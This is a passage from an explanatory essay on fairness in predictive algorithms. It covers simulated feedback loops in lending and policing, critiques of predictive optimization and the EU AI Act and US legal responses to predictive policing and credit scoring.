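F(s) is the gap at step s, and s₁ is the first step. By this measure, the profit-maximising lender did better by about 2.5 percentage points. But it would also do better if its gap grew from 20 points to 22 while the other lender's grew from 5 to 10, even though the other lender's gap would be less than half as large throughout. Anyone using the tool should therefore check the size of the gap as well as its growth.

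The opioid simulation gives some support for repairing models. Doctors and pharmacists in the United States see a score that estimates a patient's risk of opioid misuse, and a high score can lead them to prescribe less. In the simulation, changing the score at which doctors cut back hardly affected the gap between men and women. Replacing one type of model with another made the gap grow by about one percentage point less, but the average gap grew by 2.6 points, so the better model only slowed the growth.

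Simulation is quick compared with a live pilot. The full lending analysis took 2.3 hours of computing, and the policing analysis took about five days. Testing a sample of combinations, chosen so that every pair of values appeared at least once, cut these times to six minutes and about 40 hours, respectively, and identified nearly the same important factors.

The main weakness of these simulations is that nobody has checked them against real institutions. The researchers say that testing every version on real people would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They show that their results agree with earlier work, including the urn model, but this is weak confirmation because the simulations share many assumptions with that work.

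A simulation also includes only the behaviour its designers think of. Few designers would have predicted that Kentucky's judges would drift back to their old habits, or that Chicago officers might use a list of likely victims to look for suspects. A simulation is more useful for deciding what to measure. If its results depend most on crime discovered outside the hotspots, a department could survey victims there before adopting the software, then compare the simulation with what happens.

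### Fairness as a property of the institution

Narayanan argues, in the essay quoted earlier in the discussion of bail (written in 2025 for a book published in 2026), that people who test a model for fairness are usually testing the wrong thing. He thinks fairness is a property of the whole decision system, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them, so he considers it "effectively a category error" to call a model fair by itself.

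He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Even with equal error rates, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores.

His other main example is hiring software that scores candidates on video interviews. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. One such tool, Retorio, gave a candidate's video a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Equalising scores between groups would still leave the employer with a poor test. Narayanan calls efforts to make the software fair "a bandage for a bandage", because employers adopted it to cover up a hiring process that was already failing.

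He wants researchers to study how to design what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies, and one of his proposals is that institutions state their goals openly. This is hard to do. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials rarely agree on their values before looking for the best policy. Instead, they find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. But somebody has to set a predictive model's goal before training starts, and it may be an engineer who picks whatever is easiest to measure.

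Narayanan proposes combining the two processes. People with a stake in the decision would discuss goals while developers build and test the model, so they could see what each goal means in practice. This could prevent a badly chosen target or threshold. In the hospital case, it might have prompted someone to ask whether the programme was for patients who were sick or patients whose care was expensive. Combining the processes would also slow the project and lead to more open disagreement. The evidence comes from individual cases rather than trials. Narayanan gives the example of organ transplants, where he says algorithms shifted priorities towards getting the most benefit from each organ, with little public debate.

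### Appeals

Narayanan also wants better ways for people to challenge decisions, which would help correct errors about individuals. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud contributed to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to object. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

People can appeal only if they know about the decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool that helps decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment produced wrong scores because of a technical fault. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that the families could not have corrected the scores because they did not know about the fault.

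An appeal system therefore needs notices, explanations and staff with the authority to change a decision. These reduce the savings that made automation attractive, which is one reason institutions resist providing them. Narayanan says few researchers have tried to measure the cost. He imagines software that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unusual cases to a person, but in 2025 he did not think such software was close.

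Appeals do much less to address patterns across a whole group. A resident of a heavily patrolled street, for example, has no specific decision to appeal. A rejected borrower can appeal the rejection, and a successful appeal would also give the lender repayment data about someone its model had turned down. But those data would be less useful than data from random approvals, because people who appeal are probably not typical of everyone the lender rejects.

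### More places or a better model

An institution could spend the money for a predictive model on more places instead. Researchers often assume that the number of places is fixed and that the institution only needs to choose who gets them.

Suppose a city has $1 million for a support programme that costs $1,000 a person. A simple eligibility rule would admit a group in which half the people are among the neediest. A model would raise that share to 60% but cost $200,000.

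| | Places | Neediest people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,000 | 500 |
| Model | 800 | 480 |

The simple rule reaches more of the neediest people and helps 200 more people overall. In general, if the model takes a share f of the budget and raises the proportion of places that go to the neediest from p₀ to p₁, it reaches more of them only when:

(1 − f) × p₁ > p₀

An equally accurate model that cost $50,000 would reach 570 of the neediest people and be worth buying. This calculation assumes that the proportions stay the same as the number of places changes. It also leaves out the benefit to everyone else, and including that would strengthen the case for the simple rule.

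Narayanan cites *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) and related work by Perdomo as showing that, under certain conditions, spending on access can do more good than spending on better prediction. Adding places also reduces the harm from every kind of selection error, because the programme turns fewer people away. Expanding access suits health care and social services, but it makes no sense for jail or police searches, where the equivalent is to jail and search fewer people.

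### Making developers justify the prediction

Wang, Narayanan and colleagues think developers should have to justify predicting people's futures at all. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person, then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS fits this definition, but PredPol does not because it leads to decisions about places, so their argument does not directly cover patrol forecasts.

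"Against Predictive Optimization" collects 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages and studies eight in detail, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, the hospital score Impact Pro and the online lender Upstart. It tests each of the eight against seven objections, several of which concern problems described earlier, such as misleading targets and unequal error rates.

Another objection is that nobody can predict people's lives very accurately. In one study, a simple model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A further objection is that people change their behaviour in response to a score. An American proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients predicted to gain the most years of life. That would have weakened the incentive for people with kidney disease to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would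 have had a better chance of a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws, and they provide 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they claim more narrowly that these concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

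"Against Predictive Optimization" reports evidence of all seven flaws it considers in each of eight systems, but rates the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 cases, including all seven for a life insurance tool. The paper attributes this mainly to secrecy and a lack of research, which is a fair reason to demand more from developers. Still, finding a flaw does not show how much harm it does. The paper also describes the flaws as hard to fix by redesigning the system, yet changing what Impact Pro predicted removed most of its measured disparity.

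One practical alternative that Wang and colleagues propose is a partial lottery, in which an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among everyone who meets it. If 300 qualified applicants compete for 100 places, each has a one-in-three chance. The institution doesn't have to claim to know which of them will do best. It also gets outcomes from a random sample of qualified applicants, which reduces the selective labels problem. However, some stronger candidates lose to weaker ones, and they accept that a lottery may be unsuitable for bail.

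Another alternative is to use simple published categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. People could understand the categories, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. Health workers qualified partly because the public thought they deserved it, which a prediction of who would die would not reflect. But using categories can lead to more deaths. Narayanan cites a study which estimated that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives, although he doesn't endorse that policy.

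Sometimes an institution can change the outcome without ranking anyone. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances. For a court mainly worried that defendants won't return, reminders are much cheaper than jail and harm nobody.

### Ben Green's project in Memphis

Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen found bias in how people used risk scores, makes a related argument in his book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026). He describes its origins in an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*.

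Green joined a team that built a model to help Memphis decide which run-down properties to buy, repair or demolish. The team struggled to get data on every property. The system stopped working soon after the team handed over its web platform, and the city did not have the technical staff to maintain it. The biggest problem was that Memphis could not afford to act on the recommendations, which better training data would not have changed.

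Green calls the usual way of teaching and practising data science "algorithmic formalism", in which data scientists judge algorithms by technical measures such as accuracy and fairness scores. Under algorithmic realism, they would instead choose, build and evaluate projects according to their real-world effects. In Memphis, they would first have found out what the city could afford to do and who would run the system.

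This approach could prevent many failures from how people use a model, including those caused by staff who misunderstand its output or do not want the model. It lengthens the early stages of a project and may lead a team to decide against building anything. One project in Memphis cannot show how often the method improves results, but asking the method's first questions takes very little effort.

### The case for smaller repairs

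Institutions are slow to change, and Narayanan admits that reform movements in fields such as criminal justice have a mixed record. He also credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with forcing some technical corrections. Amazon scrapped a tool for screening CVs after finding it was biased against women. British police changed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements.

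Narayanan thinks such successes are rare and worries that small repairs may delay deeper reform, though he says this is hard to test. Small repairs and deeper reform are often compatible. A hospital can change its prediction target this year and spend the next decade making care easier to get. If it waited for the larger reform, patients would keep missing out on care because of a fault it already knew how to fix.

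Rejecting a model also leaves the old process in place. Wang and colleagues concede that removing a hiring algorithm does not fix the broken hiring system that made it attractive. Amsterdam, for example, went back to its biased caseworkers. Bias in human decisions can be harder to detect, because researchers can measure a central automated system more easily than thousands of separate decisions.

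Political disagreement can block either approach. A 2016 investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan argues that no fairness formula can settle how much of this disparity the company should correct, and that the public should decide through democratic politics. But he notes that redistributive policies are broadly unpopular in the United States, so a public debate may not produce the reform he wants.

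### What European law bans

The EU's AI Act bars police and others from using AI to assess the risk that a particular person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. The law firm Holla's guide, *The AI Act explained*, lists nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car among these traits. According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban applies to suppliers as well as users and aims to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*.

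The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the law does not prohibit crime forecasting in general. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that the ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Act classifies these tools as high-risk, so they must meet stricter requirements.

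That exception protects people only if someone actually makes the assessment. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes an American case in which officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, after facial recognition software matched her face. The software's manufacturer said police must corroborate its results independently. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail.

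Place-based forecasts also fall outside the ban, according to CMS. The ban covers assessments of the risk that a specific person will offend, and a forecast for a street is not about anyone in particular. A resident may still face more stops because of the forecast. The ban therefore does not cover the form of predictive policing for which the theory of runaway feedback is most developed.

### A legal duty to control feedback loops

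A separate rule in *Article 15* of the Act covers feedback loops. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain. A measure like Ensign's filter for police discoveries could satisfy this rule.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. Developers therefore have to consider what happens after release, as well as correct the original training data.

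The rule may still miss many feedback loops. It is unclear whether software that scores streets instead of people counts as high-risk. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if a lender replaces its model every two years with one trained on the old model's decisions. That lender would have the selective labels problem even though neither model changed while in use.

Enforcement could be difficult in policing. Suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, partly to catch risks from continued learning. But the Act's recital on this requirement says monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data held by police. If patrol logs count as such data, the supplier may not get the records it needs to detect a feedback loop.

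Another rule concerns use more directly. An introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities that use high-risk systems, and organisations that use them to assess creditworthiness, must first assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The assessment could raise questions about appeals or about what happens to people with high scores, but it does not guarantee that the institution will change anything.

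None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the start date for systems used in areas such as law enforcement and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the main high-risk obligations. The ban on certain individual crime predictions stays in force.

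The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also acknowledges that harmful bias can result from the actions of organisations that use a system, as well as those of its developers, so it lets those organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Processing this data may help an authority notice unequal treatment, but somebody still has to change the practice that causes it.

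### American lending rules and city bans

Disparate impact is the American legal doctrine that best addresses harmful uses of a model. Under this doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification can be unlawful, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A lender could therefore be liable for using a credit score even if the score uses accurate data and leaves out race.

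Federal support for the disparate-impact doctrine weakened in 2025. In an April executive order, President Trump told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact claims from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

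Some American cities have gone further than the EU on policing. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020. New Orleans passed restrictions that December, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing budget pressure.

### When a department stops forecasting

A ban stops the software from directing patrols, but it may not change where officers go. Nobody appears to have published a careful comparison of patrols, stops and arrests before and after a city abandoned forecasting. Such a comparison would be especially difficult for 2020, when the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder changed both crime and policing.

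Some of the same patterns would probably continue if police dropped the software. Oakland's drug arrests were heavily concentrated in a few areas without PredPol. In the Los Angeles trial, the overall ethnic mix of arrests hardly depended on which map officers had, and The Markup found no clear link between forecasts and arrest rates in 11 agencies. If the software had little effect on what officers did, dropping it would change little for residents.

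The feedback loop in the urn model can arise without software. A commander who sends patrols wherever officers recorded the most crime last month can create it with a paper map. To weaken the loop, the department would have to change how it assigns patrols or counts discoveries, for example by giving less weight to offences that officers found themselves.

Ending forecasts can also do harm. The closest evidence comes from the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, where officers stopped seeing some of PredPol's boxes. Jabri's estimates imply that hiding these boxes increased serious crime in them but reduced the racial gap in some arrests. This was only a partial withdrawal, since the software kept sending officers to other boxes.

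A city that plans to stop forecasting crime could learn much more by withdrawing the software from a few randomly chosen districts at a time than by withdrawing it everywhere at once. It would need to keep patrol logs and survey residents about crime and police stops in every district, including those still using the forecasts.
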